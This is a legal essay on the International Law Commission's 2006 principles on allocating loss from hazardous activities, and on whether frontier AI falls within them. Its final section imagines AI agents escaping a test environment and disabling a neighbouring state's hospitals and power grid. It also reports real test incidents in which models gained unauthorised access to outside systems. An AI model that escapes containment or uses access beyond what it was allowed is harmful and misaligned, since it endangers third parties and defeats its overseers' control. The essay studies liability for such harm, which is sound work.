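# The International Law Commission's 2006 Principles on Allocating Loss from Hazardous Activities, and Whether They Fit Frontier AI

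## What the principles are and how they came about

The 2006 principles on the allocation of loss are eight short provisions on who should pay when a dangerous but lawful activity in one state causes damage in another. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed them in June 2006, and the General Assembly annexed them to its resolution 61/36 on 4 December. They are not binding on states. Their main recommendation is that whoever runs the activity should pay without the victim having to prove fault, and should hold insurance or other security to cover the compensation. The state where the activity takes place should ensure that more money is available if this runs out.

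Suppose a state licenses a chemical plant on a river that flows into a neighbouring country. The regulator assesses the risk properly, inspects the plant and enforces the licence, but a tank still ruptures. The spill kills fish downstream and leaves a town without drinking water. The neighbouring government will struggle to show that the first state broke international law, because running a chemical plant is legal and the state took the care that international law requires. The townspeople can try to sue the company, but they may have to do so in a foreign court, prove negligence inside a plant they have never seen, and then collect from a company with no money left. Unless some rule shifts the loss to someone else, the people harmed bear it themselves.

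The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) includes a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, which describes several ways harm can occur even when a state has done its duty. The operator may have followed preventive measures that proved inadequate. The particular risk may have been impossible to identify when the state first authorised the activity. Or the damage may have built up gradually, in which case victims seldom claim, because they cannot easily show what caused it.

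According to *Progressing international law*, an article by a New Zealander elected to the Commission in 2021, its 34 members serve in a private capacity and advise governments on the rules of international law. The Commission's *About the Commission* describes the two tasks its statute gives it. Codification means formulating rules more precisely in fields where states already have extensive practice, and progressive development means preparing draft conventions on subjects that international law does not yet regulate or on which state practice is still thin. The Commission sends its drafts to the General Assembly, where the Sixth Committee, made up of government representatives, debates them. Governments may then negotiate a treaty from a draft or leave it as it is.

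States have left the 2006 principles as they are. A General Assembly resolution of this sort is a recommendation, so states are not legally bound to follow it, and victims cannot sue on the basis of it alone. The Commission hoped the principles would guide states on hazardous activities that no treaty covers and indicate what negotiators should address when they draft one. Most of the text therefore uses "should". A few provisions use "shall", though the word creates no obligation of its own because the text is not binding. These provisions include the ban on discriminating between victims and the duty to notify neighbouring states of an incident, which falls on the State of origin (the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place).

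The annex to the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) is barely three pages long, and its substance fits in a table.

| Principle | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope of application | Covers transboundary damage from hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit |
| 2. Use of terms | Defines damage, environment, hazardous activity, State of origin, victim and operator, among others |
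| 3. Purposes | Prompt and adequate compensation for victims; protection of the environment |
| 4. Prompt and adequate compensation | Operator liability without proof of fault; compulsory financial security; industry funds where appropriate; further money through the State of origin |
| 5. Response measures | Notice to affected states, action to limit the damage, cooperation |
| 6. International and domestic remedies | Courts with the power to hear claims; remedies for foreign victims no worse than those for local ones |
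| 7. Development of specific international regimes | Treaties for particular kinds of activity, with supplementary funds |
| 8. Implementation | National laws and other measures, applied without discrimination |

The principles define a hazardous activity as one that carries a risk of causing significant harm, and damage as significant damage to people, property or the environment.

### Responsibility for a breach, liability for a risk

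International lawyers distinguish state responsibility from liability. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that violates an obligation owed to another state must answer for the violation. Liability, as the International Law Commission uses the word here, concerns paying for the harm that a lawful activity causes. The Commission treated the two subjects separately because it considered that liability for risk rests on an "entirely different basis". Its *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) explains that states may permit activities that could harm their neighbours, but one limit on that freedom is that compensation may be due even though the activity remains lawful.

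The same accident can fall under both headings. A state that licenses a plant without assessing the risk to its neighbours breaches its duty of prevention, but the breach does not make the plant itself illegal. The injured state may then pursue a claim for the breach, and the 2006 principles do not affect that claim. The principles themselves assume that the state of origin has met its prevention duties. Those duties require due diligence, or proper care, so an accident can still happen when a state has met them.

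This assumption defines the Commission's subject, but nothing in principle 1 makes it a condition that a claimant has to satisfy. A town with a poisoned water supply does not need to find out whether the foreign regulator behaved well before it claims against the company. That would be hard to establish, since most of the evidence would be in the regulator's own files.

Some lawyers have doubted whether the law needs to distinguish between responsibility for breaches and liability for harm caused without a breach. The environmental lawyer Alan Boyle raised the question in the subtitle of a 1990 article, which the commentary cites. The doubt has some basis, because the more demanding the duty of care, the more accidents count as breaches and the fewer remain for a separate law of liability. Still, the distinction is useful in practice because it lets a government pay, or make its companies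 pay, without admitting a violation of international law, which governments are reluctant to do.

The Commission's case for compensating victims even when nobody did wrong starts from two premises in its commentary. Hazardous activities are essential for economic development and benefit society, so states should be free to allow them. The people these activities injure abroad are "innocent victims" and should not bear the cost. Because the operator gains from the activity, it is the natural one to pay first. This is the polluter-pays principle, under which the price of an activity should include the damage it does, and the Commission called it an essential component of the scheme. The Commission also expected the prospect of paying to make operators more careful, but it listed this among the secondary aims, behind compensation and the protection of the environment.

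### The drafting, from 1978 to 2006

According to the UN Sixth Committee's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, the topic goes back to a General Assembly resolution of 30 November 1973, which asked the Commission to study liability for activities other than wrongful acts, separately and at an appropriate time. The Commission took up the topic in 1978, under the title "International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law", and completed the principles in 2006.

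For each topic, the Commission appoints one member as special rapporteur, who writes the reports and proposes the text. The first on this topic was Robert Quentin-Baxter of New Zealand, who wrote five reports between 1980 and 1984. His 1982 outline said that "an innocent victim should not be left to bear loss or injury", and this idea set the direction of the later work. He proposed five draft articles, but the Commission had not yet decided to send them to its Drafting Committee when he died in 1984.

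Julio Barboza took over in 1985 and produced twelve more reports. In 1992 the Commission resolved to work in stages, with prevention ahead of remedies, but the working group that Barboza chaired in 1996 put both into a single draft. Under its liability provisions, the State of origin and the affected State would have negotiated compensation, taking into account ten listed factors, such as how far each benefited from the activity. The victim was not to bear "the entire loss", a weaker promise than Quentin-Baxter's. A clause in square brackets, which mark an unsettled point, would have extended the draft to activities that carried no significant risk beforehand but still caused significant harm. The 2006 principles contain neither the negotiation scheme nor the bracketed clause. Under them, compensation comes first from the operator, and the activity must have carried the risk from the start.

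In 1997 the Commission split the subject, decided to deal with prevention first, and appointed Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao as special rapporteur. Work on prevention went quickly by the standards of the topic. The Commission adopted seventeen articles on first reading in 1998 and a final text of nineteen articles with a preamble in 2001 (International Law Commission, 2006).

The 2001 prevention articles require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The state must require prior authorisation for any activity in scope and any major change to one, including activities already under way, and must base its decision on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the states likely to be affected, give them the technical information, and delay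 its decision for up to six months while they reply. The states then consult, if any of them requests it, and seek a solution that balances their interests. If consultations fail, the state of origin may still go ahead, but it must take the other states' interests into account. A state that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds for concern can demand an explanation, and the public at risk is entitled to information. The 2006 principles have the same scope, so they cover accidents from any activity that requires authorisation under the 2001 articles.

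The General Assembly then asked the Commission to return to liability, and in 2002 Rao became special rapporteur for the second half as well. According to AALCO (2005), the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, he proposed twelve principles, which a working group revised into eight. The Commission adopted the eight on first reading in 2004 and gave governments until 1 January 2006 to comment. It debated Rao's third report over four days in May 2006 and adopted the principles on second reading, its final approval, on 2 June. According to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2006), the committee approved the draft resolution without a vote on 9 November, and the Assembly passed it as resolution 61/36 on 4 December.

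### Why principles and not a treaty

The International Law Commission's *Fifty-eighth Session (2006)* recommends that the General Assembly endorse the loss principles by resolution and urge states to take national and international action. This was a lighter recommendation than a convention, which the Commission had proposed for the prevention articles in 2001 and proposed at the same 2006 session for diplomatic protection, the law under which a state takes up the claims of its own nationals. The preamble to the loss principles accordingly opens with "The General Assembly", whereas the preamble to the prevention articles opens with "The States Parties", as a treaty would.

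In the commentary, the Commission explained why it chose non-binding principles. It meant the regime to be general, covering hazardous activities of every kind, and residual, filling the gaps that specialised treaties leave. Oil tankers, nuclear reactors and chemical works, for example, may need different arrangements. Countries also differ in their legal systems and stages of economic development. A binding text would have required states to harmonise their national laws on compensation, which the Commission considered "fraught with difficulties". It also judged that the substance was more likely to gain wide acceptance in the form of principles.

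That last argument has a weakness. States more readily accept a text they don't have to apply, so wide acceptance may not lead to compensation for any victim. But a strong treaty in force everywhere was an unlikely alternative. The prevention articles, for which the Commission did recommend a convention, have not become one either. In *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, Bigge (2022) told delegates on behalf of the United States that both texts were resources for action in specific contexts and had never been meant as the basis of a global treaty. This is a fair description of the loss principles, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's recommendation of a convention on prevention.

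The Commission had asked the General Assembly to endorse the principles and urge states to carry them out. In resolution 61/36, the Assembly instead "takes note" of them and commends them to the attention of governments. It commended them again in December 2007, in resolution 62/68, "without prejudice to any future action".

The Commission also wrote that it had not tried to identify which parts of the loss principles were already customary international law, and that its wording should not affect the question. Customary rules bind states, with or without a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as legally required. On prevention, however, the Commission quoted a leading textbook by Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle for the view that there is "ample authority" for treating provisions of the prevention articles as a codification of existing law. A government can therefore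 rely on the Commission's work with some confidence if it accuses a neighbour of licensing a dangerous plant without an assessment, but it needs other evidence to claim that existing law requires the neighbour to impose liability without fault on its companies.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training, testing and releasing them. The Commission did not have it in mind. Its examples are smelter fumes, oil spills, nuclear installations and industrial accidents, and it framed both texts around harm caused by an activity's physical consequences.

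The principles might apply to AI because the Commission deliberately left open which activities they cover. It explained that any list would probably be incomplete and might soon need revision as technology developed. It also counted as hazardous any activity with a low probability of causing disastrous harm across a border, and many people who worry about advanced AI describe its danger in similar terms. Companies in a few countries build the leading models, but people nearly everywhere use them or live with the effects of their use, so a serious accident could easily injure people far from the state able to regulate the developer. States have concluded liability treaties for nuclear accidents, oil pollution and damage by space objects, but not for AI. The principles are a residual text, meant for activities that no specific treaty covers. Whether they can fill the gap for AI depends mainly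 on their scope, especially on how broadly the Commission meant the word "physical".

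## Which activities and which damage the principles cover

Principle 1 applies the principles to "transboundary damage caused by hazardous activities not prohibited by international law". The International Law Commission interpreted this as setting four conditions: the activity must be lawful under international law, it must carry a risk of significant harm, the harm must cross from one state into another, and the harm must result from the activity's physical consequences. Principle 2 then defines the damage for which victims can claim, so some people hurt by an accident that meets all four conditions can still have no claim.

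Nearly every commercial activity is lawful in the sense the principles require. The condition concerns only international law, so the principles still cover a chemical plant that breaks its domestic licence. They would not cover atmospheric nuclear testing by a party to the 1963 test ban treaty, and claims for the fallout would come under the law of state responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), whose scope the principles share, a state can rely on the prevention rules and still argue later that the activity was prohibited.

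### How much risk

The Commission measured risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of the harm it would do, an idea it borrowed from the UN Economic Commission for Europe's 1990 code of conduct on accidental river pollution. The principles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm, but not those with a very low probability of merely significant harm. Most of what lawyers call ultrahazardous activities, such as running a nuclear reactor, are covered because of the scale of a possible disaster, although operators rarely expect one.

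The Commission gave no figures, but the simplest way to combine the probability of damage with its size is to multiply them. Suppose one plant has a one in ten chance each year of causing $10 million of damage abroad, and another has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $100 billion. Both have an expected damage of $1 million a year. A workshop with a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of damage has an expected damage of only $100 a year. The Commission did not want states to have to authorise and assess "virtually any activity", which is a reason to exclude such a workshop. However, the text does not require multiplication, and a court could reasonably give a possible catastrophe more weight than this method would.

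Risk in this sense is objective. It depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time, so an activity is still hazardous if its operator underestimated the danger or never noticed it. The same standard can defeat a victim's claim, because later harm does not make an activity hazardous in retrospect if no informed observer could have seen the danger. Rao left the 1996 draft's bracketed clause on such cases out of the 1998 text, according to his own account of the drafting (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023).

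An activity can also become hazardous after it has begun. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes risky to operate after an earthquake weakens it. New scientific knowledge can have the same effect by revealing a flaw in a structure that everyone had thought sound. The 2006 commentary describes the covered activities as those that "originally" carried a risk. This probably means that the risk must exist before the accident, not necessarily when the activity began, because the Commission meant the two texts to cover the same activities.

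At several stages of the drafting, people proposed an annex listing the activities covered, which states could lengthen or shorten. The Commission worried that a list would date quickly. More fundamentally, it objected that outside a few fields such as nuclear power and space flight, the risk of an activity depends on how, where and for what purpose people carry it out. A solvent that is harmless in a school laboratory may be a serious danger in a storage tank beside an international river. States can still draw up their own lists. The Council of Europe's 1993 Lugano Convention on environmental liability, for example, names waste incineration among its dangerous activities.

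Some governments welcomed the decision when the Sixth Committee debated the principles in 2006, according to the UN Secretariat's *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2007). But it also creates uncertainty, because an operator or insurer cannot look up whether the principles apply to a new technology. In practice, the state of origin is the first to judge this, when it decides whether the activity needs authorisation.

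### What "significant" means

The word "significant" helps to determine which activities are hazardous, and after an accident it determines which losses count as damage. The Commission used it to mean harm that is more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect on, for example, health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. This is a lower bar than the one in the Trail Smelter arbitration, a dispute over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The tribunal spoke of "serious consequence" and required clear and convincing evidence of injury.

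Deciding whether a loss is significant still takes some judgement. The Commission accepted that a loss may be significant in one region but not in another, and that what counts as significant can change over time, as it has for air and water pollution.

The Commission set a threshold because neighbouring states constantly affect each other through lawful activities and have to tolerate small effects, and because it wanted to discourage frivolous claims. This reasoning suits disputes between governments better than claims by individuals. If a spill damages gardens on both banks of a border river, a gardener in the state of origin may be able to recover a small loss under domestic law, while a gardener on the foreign bank must first show that her loss is significant.

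Several governments made this objection in 2006. Some wanted a lower threshold, and others pointed out that some existing liability treaties have none. According to the International Law Commission's meeting record, one of its members had argued in 2003 that "appreciable" harm should be enough for compensation. The ban on discriminating against foreign victims does not clearly solve the problem, because the principles cover only transboundary damage and the definition of damage already contains the threshold. The definition also does not settle whether thousands of small losses from one accident can be added together to count as significant. A state that puts the principles into national law could avoid both problems by also compensating smaller losses, which the text does not prohibit.

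### Across a border, by physical means

The activity must take place in one state's territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control, and the damage must occur in another state's territory or in places under that other state's jurisdiction or control. The two states do not need to share a border. Jurisdiction covers ships, so the state of origin for a tanker accident is normally the state whose flag the tanker flies, even if the tanker is passing through another country's territorial sea. Control covers places that a state holds without legal title, as in an unlawful occupation. On this point the Commission relied on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Namibia, which based South Africa's liability on its physical control of the territory.

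The requirement that the harm be physical is less obvious from the text, because the word "physical" appears neither in principle 1 nor in principle 2's definition of a hazardous activity. The requirement comes from article 1 of the 2001 prevention articles, and the commentary applies it to the 2006 principles.

The Commission said an activity must have a physical quality that produces physical consequences across a border, and those consequences must result in significant harm. It gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. The principles cover an accidental explosion, because that danger comes from what the stockpile is made of. They do not cover harm from a government using the weapons in a war, because that use does not follow from the nature of storing them.

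The physical condition excludes harm from trade, monetary, fiscal and socio-economic policy. If a government subsidises a steel mill near its border, the smoke may damage crops in the neighbouring country and the cheap steel may bankrupt the neighbour's own mills, but only the farmers' losses fall within the principles. The Commission said it excluded economic policy to keep the subject manageable, and it did not argue that such policy does less harm than pollution. There is also a strong practical case for the exclusion, because central banks and finance ministries routinely cause losses abroad, and few governments would support a text that might make them pay for a rise in interest rates. The physical condition is also the most difficult of the four for AI, since a model is software.

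"Physical" describes how the harm spreads. A gas cloud that forces a foreign port to close for a week has physical consequences even if the only loss is income. The definition of damage determines whether the port's customers can claim that income.

### The five heads of damage

Principle 2 lists five kinds of damage. The chemical spill in a border river gives an example of each.

| Head of damage | Example from the spill |
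|---|---|
| Loss of life or personal injury | Townspeople fall ill from the water |
| Loss of, or damage to, property, including cultural heritage | Chemicals ruin a factory's pumps or stain an old bridge |
| Loss or damage by impairment of the environment | Fish die and the wetland downstream degrades |
| Costs of reasonable measures to reinstate property or the environment | The authorities restock the river and replant its banks |
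| Costs of reasonable response measures | Emergency crews contain the spill and clean the water |

The last three rows cover claims for damage to nature itself, even if nobody is hurt and nobody's property is affected. Principle 2 defines the environment broadly, to include air, water, soil, plants, animals and "the characteristic aspects of the landscape", so the loss of a beautiful view can count. Some governments feared that such a broad definition would lead to many more claims.

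Courts had disagreed about this kind of damage. After the supertanker Amoco Cadiz was wrecked off Brittany in 1978, a federal court in Illinois awarded the French claimants about $85 million, nearly half of it interest, but nothing for the sea life killed by the oil. It reasoned that nobody owned the animals, so nobody had standing to claim for them. An Italian appeal court took the opposite view after the tanker Patmos spilled 1,000 tonnes of oil in 1985, treating the Italian state as a trustee for the community. It rejected its experts' attempt to calculate the loss from the fish that the polluted water could have supported, and instead awarded 2,100 million lire, an amount it considered fair.

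The Commission sided with the Italian approach, and later practice supported it. The United Nations Compensation Commission, which handled claims against Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, awarded Jordan $160 million for lost rangeland and habitats. Damage to nature is still difficult to value, and as Patmos shows, courts may have to rely heavily on estimates.

The word "reasonable" limits claims for restoration and clean-up. Costs should not be excessively disproportionate to the benefit, and restoration aims to keep the environment functioning and need not return it exactly to its original state. If restoration is impossible, the responsible party may pay for an equivalent elsewhere, such as a new wetland.

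A victim can be any person, company or state that suffers damage, and a community can claim as a group. In the Amoco Cadiz case, the claimants included French communes, businesses, associations and the national government. States also claim as custodians of public property, and some national laws and treaties allow environmental organisations to sue. Damage inside the state of origin is not transboundary, but the Commission noted that compensation funds might also pay people injured there.

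### Lost income and the empty hotel

Suppose an oil spill reaches a seaside resort and guests cancel their bookings. The oil covers one hotel's private beach. Another hotel, a mile inland, loses just as many guests even though no oil reaches its property.

The beachfront hotel lost bookings because its property was damaged. Lawyers call this consequential economic loss. The commentary places it under the first two heads of damage, along with the wages an injured person cannot earn. The inland hotel has suffered pure economic loss, a loss of money that does not result from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. According to the commentary, claims of this kind have had little success in the past.

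The inland hotel may still be able to recover its lost income under the principles. According to the commentary, a loss of income "may fall" under the environmental head of damage if it derives directly from an economic interest in using the environment. The Commission took this wording from two treaty protocols, one from 1999 on hazardous waste and one from 2003 on industrial accidents that pollute shared waters. A hotel that sells rooms beside a clean sea arguably has such an interest, and so do fishermen who can't put out their nets. The hotel would have to deduct whatever it saved by having fewer guests.

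Other businesses are in a weaker position. A factory far from the coast might stop production because the authorities have closed the port that supplies its parts. It has suffered no injury or property damage and has no obvious interest in the use of the sea. For loss of income that an incident causes directly, where no specific law applies, the Commission wrote only that "it would be reasonable to expect" efforts to ensure that the victim is not left uncompensated. This expresses a hope without identifying who should make the efforts, and the five heads of damage in principle 2 do not mention income.

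Stopping there is defensible, because the economic effects of a major accident spread through suppliers and customers with no natural end. The lawyer Lucas Bergkamp, whom the commentary cites, warned that such open-ended liability would discourage operators from getting proper insurance. But when a claim fails, the loss stays with a business that had no part in the accident and no way to prevent it, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of protecting innocent victims. National laws differ on which of these losses they cover. The US Oil Pollution Act allows claims for profits lost through the destruction of natural resources, and Finland compensates pure economic loss unless it is insignificant. The inland hotel's chances of compensation therefore depend heavily on which country's law applies.

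### The high seas and other places under no state's control

On 10 November 1988 the tanker Odyssey broke apart in the North Atlantic, 700 miles off Canada, with 132,000 tons of crude oil on board. The oil reached no state's shores and nobody took any action. *Introduction* (Craik, Davenport and Mackenzie, 2023) describes the case at the start of a book on liability for harm to the global commons. These are the areas under no state's jurisdiction, chiefly the high seas and the deep seabed, and often Antarctica, the atmosphere and outer space.

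The 2006 principles cover transboundary damage only in places under some state's jurisdiction or control, so they would not have covered harm to the open ocean from the Odyssey's oil. They would have covered the damage if the oil had fouled another country's ship or drilling platform, or drifted ashore.

The Commission considered including the commons but concluded that they needed separate treatment. Julio Barboza, Rao's predecessor, had looked at the question in 1996. Rao explains that states had usually protected the commons by banning particular substances or activities, and that a breach of such a ban falls under state responsibility. Harm that had no measurable physical effect on any state's people, property or resources was also hard to fit into a scheme for compensating victims.

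That difficulty was smaller by 2006, because the principles by then accepted damage to the environment as damage in its own right. It is harder to say who could claim for damage to the high seas, since no state holds them in trust as it can a river that belongs to it. One suggestion in the Sixth Committee would have avoided part of this problem by covering, at the least, damage caused by activities in a state of origin and the cost of response measures that another state takes in the commons. A government that had cleaned up after the Odyssey could then have claimed its costs.

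Other rules do not fill the gap. *Liability for Environmental Harm to the Global Commons* points out that the treaty on civil liability for tanker spills also excludes environmental harm beyond national jurisdiction. The book's *Conclusion* found that states had little interest in liability rules, even while they were negotiating a new treaty to protect the ocean beyond national jurisdiction.

Work on prevention has gone further. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) proposed to take up the part of the subject that the 2001 prevention articles had left out. They were rapporteurs for the Institut de Droit International (Institute of International Law), an association of international lawyers whose resolutions do not bind states, and Rao sat on the committee that worked with them. They noted that courts had repeatedly affirmed a duty to prevent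 environmental harm beyond national jurisdiction, but that little concrete state practice supported it.

The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* is a resolution of seven articles adopted in Rabat on 27 August 2025. It covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Its definition of risk follows the Commission's, which ranges from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disaster, and adds long-term impacts. States must exercise due diligence over public and private operators. When there are plausible indications that a proposed activity may cause harm, they must ensure that someone assesses the risk before the activity goes ahead. If the assessment shows a risk, they must notify all other states and consult on how to prevent the harm.

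The resolution's most important addition is that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, and any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaking them. If the Odyssey's flag state had failed to supervise the ship properly, even a country with no Atlantic coast could have held that state responsible.

The resolution contains no article on compensation. The ordinary law of state responsibility would still apply, but only if a state had breached an obligation. If the flag state had been careful and the tanker had broken up anyway, the resolution would give no one a claim against the shipowner and would provide no insurance or fund to pay for a clean-up.

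## Whether frontier AI development counts as a hazardous activity

Some frontier AI work probably meets the four conditions in principle 1, but this depends on what the developer is doing and what goes wrong. The International Law Commission never applied its conditions to software, so any answer for AI has to be inferred from its two commentaries, and a court might reach a different conclusion.

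Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is inherent in the way companies develop and supply AI, and that liability rules confined to one country will increasingly fail its victims. Tran examines schemes for nuclear accidents, environmental harm and vaccine injuries for features that might work for AI, such as pooled compensation funds and strict liability, which does not require the victim to prove fault. Tran's subject is the design of a future regime. Whether the 2006 principles already cover AI is a narrower question that depends on the Commission's wording.

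### A power failure in State B

Suppose a company in State A is testing AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction. The agents run on the company's own servers in State A. Without being told to attack anything, they escape the test environment and disable the computers that hospitals and power companies in State B depend on. Patients die when equipment stops, and the power failure wrecks machinery and spoils refrigerated medicines. State B and its hospitals spend heavily on generators, moving patients and restoring the systems. Businesses that suffered no physical damage lose income because they cannot trade without power.

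| Loss in State B | Amount | Place in principle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and physical damage | $3 billion | Personal injury and property |
| Emergency response | $1 billion | Costs of reasonable response measures |
| Lost business that no physical damage caused | $16 billion | No clear head of damage |

Even if the accident falls within the principles, the victims have a clear claim to only $4 billion of the $20 billion. A cold store whose stock spoils has suffered property damage, and can claim for both the stock and the profit it would have made on it. The shop next door that closes for a week has lost only income. Its claim is weaker than that of the inland hotel in the oil spill, which could at least argue that its income depended on a clean sea. The shop has no such argument because the agents have not impaired the environment.

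Response costs could extend beyond State B, because the International Law Commission included reasonable measures that anyone takes, after the damage has occurred, to prevent or reduce possible loss. If hospitals in State C hear of the attack and disconnect their own systems for two days, they could argue that the cost qualifies, even though nothing has gone wrong there.

### Lawfulness and risk

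The activity easily meets the requirement that international law not prohibit it. No treaty bans companies from training, testing or releasing a frontier model. The break-in may be a crime in both countries, but the activity in question is running AI agents, and only international law matters for this requirement. If State A's government had ordered the attack, State B could instead pursue State A for a breach of international law.

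The Commission also wrote that the activities it had in mind have "an element of human causation". People built the agents, started them and gave them access to computers, which should be enough to meet this condition even though the agents picked their own targets. Although a company that stores explosives does not decide when they go off, storing them still involves human causation.

The company in State A would have a better argument about risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that in July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models'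 capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could rule out misalignment with confidence. The review is itself limited, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI speeding up AI research, and draws on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

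An activity found to be low-risk can still fall under the principles, because they cover a low probability of disastrous harm, but they do not put a number on "low". In the State B case, the deaths, injuries and physical damage come to $3 billion. If the chance of such an accident were one in 3,000 a year, the expected damage would be $1 million a year, the same as for the two hazardous plants in the earlier example. If it were one in 30 million, the expected damage would be $100 a year, the same as for the workshop that the Commission would probably have left out. Any estimate for a real developer would be very uncertain, and Tran considers both the likelihood and the severity of AI harms indeterminate.

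Uncertainty about the probability of harm need not favour the developer. The Commission asked what harm a properly informed observer would have seen as possible, which does not require a calculation. But it also wanted the combined effect of probability and harm to reach a certain level, and a state cannot judge that without at least a rough idea of the probability. The commentaries contain no rule for cases where experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

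METR's reason for its finding affects how long the finding will hold. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The Commission allowed for activities that become hazardous later, as with the reservoir after an earthquake, so a regulator could not rely for long on a judgement about last summer's models.

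### Training, testing, release and use

In the Commission's view, risk usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. That view is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help one customer with a school essay and another with the controls of a water plant. If it does apply, frontier AI, like chemistry, is too broad a category to classify as hazardous or not. A state would have to look at what the developer does with a particular model and under what conditions.

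Training alone seems the weakest candidate for a hazardous activity. A model with no connection to the outside world can do little harm abroad while it is being trained. Not all training is so isolated, since developers now let models practise tasks with real tools, and METR's investigators mention incidents during training at OpenAI. But if training goes smoothly and the harm comes a year later, the link between them is remote. The principles focus on whoever controls the activity when the incident occurs, and by then training is over, even if it created the danger, as manufacturing explosives does. A data centre's ordinary hazards are a separate matter. The principles apply if exhaust from its generators damages crops across a border, whatever its computers are used for.

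The case for counting internal testing as hazardous is much stronger. Developers test models before release, and they sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts the scan had missed.

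Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Four in 481 million is a low rate, but most of those transcripts probably involved little opportunity for harm. The rate was far higher in a test that offered more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. The difference in rates supports the Commission's view that risk depends largely on context and manner of operation.

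It also suggests that a state could reasonably treat some testing as hazardous but not the rest. Anthropic's own report, in assessing misalignment, rates catastrophic harm as less likely from outside customers' use than from use inside the company. A sceptic can reply that unauthorised access is a long way from a disaster, and that a fair chance of minor harm does not satisfy the principles.

Developers release models in two main ways. Many run the model on servers they control and give customers access, so they can watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Publication is harder to undo, which makes the risk greater for a model with dangerous abilities. For most models and most users, the risk is still slight.

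Whether a customer's use of a model counts as a hazardous activity depends on what the customer does with it. An office that uses a model to draft letters is not engaged in a hazardous activity, but a company that lets a model operate a power grid's switches may be. Running a grid is dangerous even without AI, however.

The Commission's exception for certain ultrahazardous activities supports a serious argument against judging AI case by case. It made the exception because activities such as nuclear power are dangerous almost wherever people carry them on. A model able to break into most computer systems without help might belong in the same class, since a single mistake in any setting could be disastrous. METR's finding that limited capabilities still kept the risk down suggests that the July models did not belong there, but the argument will become stronger if that finding changes.

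### Whether the consequences are physical

The physical condition is the hardest for AI to meet. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) requires the activity to have a physical quality and a physical link to its effects abroad. Those effects must be of a kind that may arise "out of the very nature of the activity or situation in question".

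If a court took this literally, almost no harm from software would qualify. Computers have physical qualities, such as the heat they give off and the electricity they use, but the power failure in State B results from the instructions the agents sent, not from these qualities. A lawyer for the victims might answer that instructions travel as electrical signals, which are physical. But that argument would also cover bank transfers and a central bank's decisions on interest rates, and the Commission certainly meant to exclude the latter.

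A better argument starts from the purpose of the condition, which was to exclude harm from economic policy. A blackout that stops ventilators has little in common with that kind of harm. The Commission said the test requires physical consequences across a border which "in turn, result in significant harm", and the State B case fits this sequence because the grid fails and then people die. The Commission also admitted that it could not forecast every future form of transboundary harm. On this reading, an activity meets the condition if it produces a physical event in the other state, however the cause reached that state.

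The wording favours the narrow reading, because the Commission said that the activities "must themselves have a physical quality", but the purpose favours the wide one. On an intermediate reading, running agents able to operate pumps, switches or laboratory equipment has a physical quality in itself, while running a model that only produces text does not. The Commission invited states to specify activities, so a state that puts the principles into its own law can avoid the question by naming software that disables essential services.

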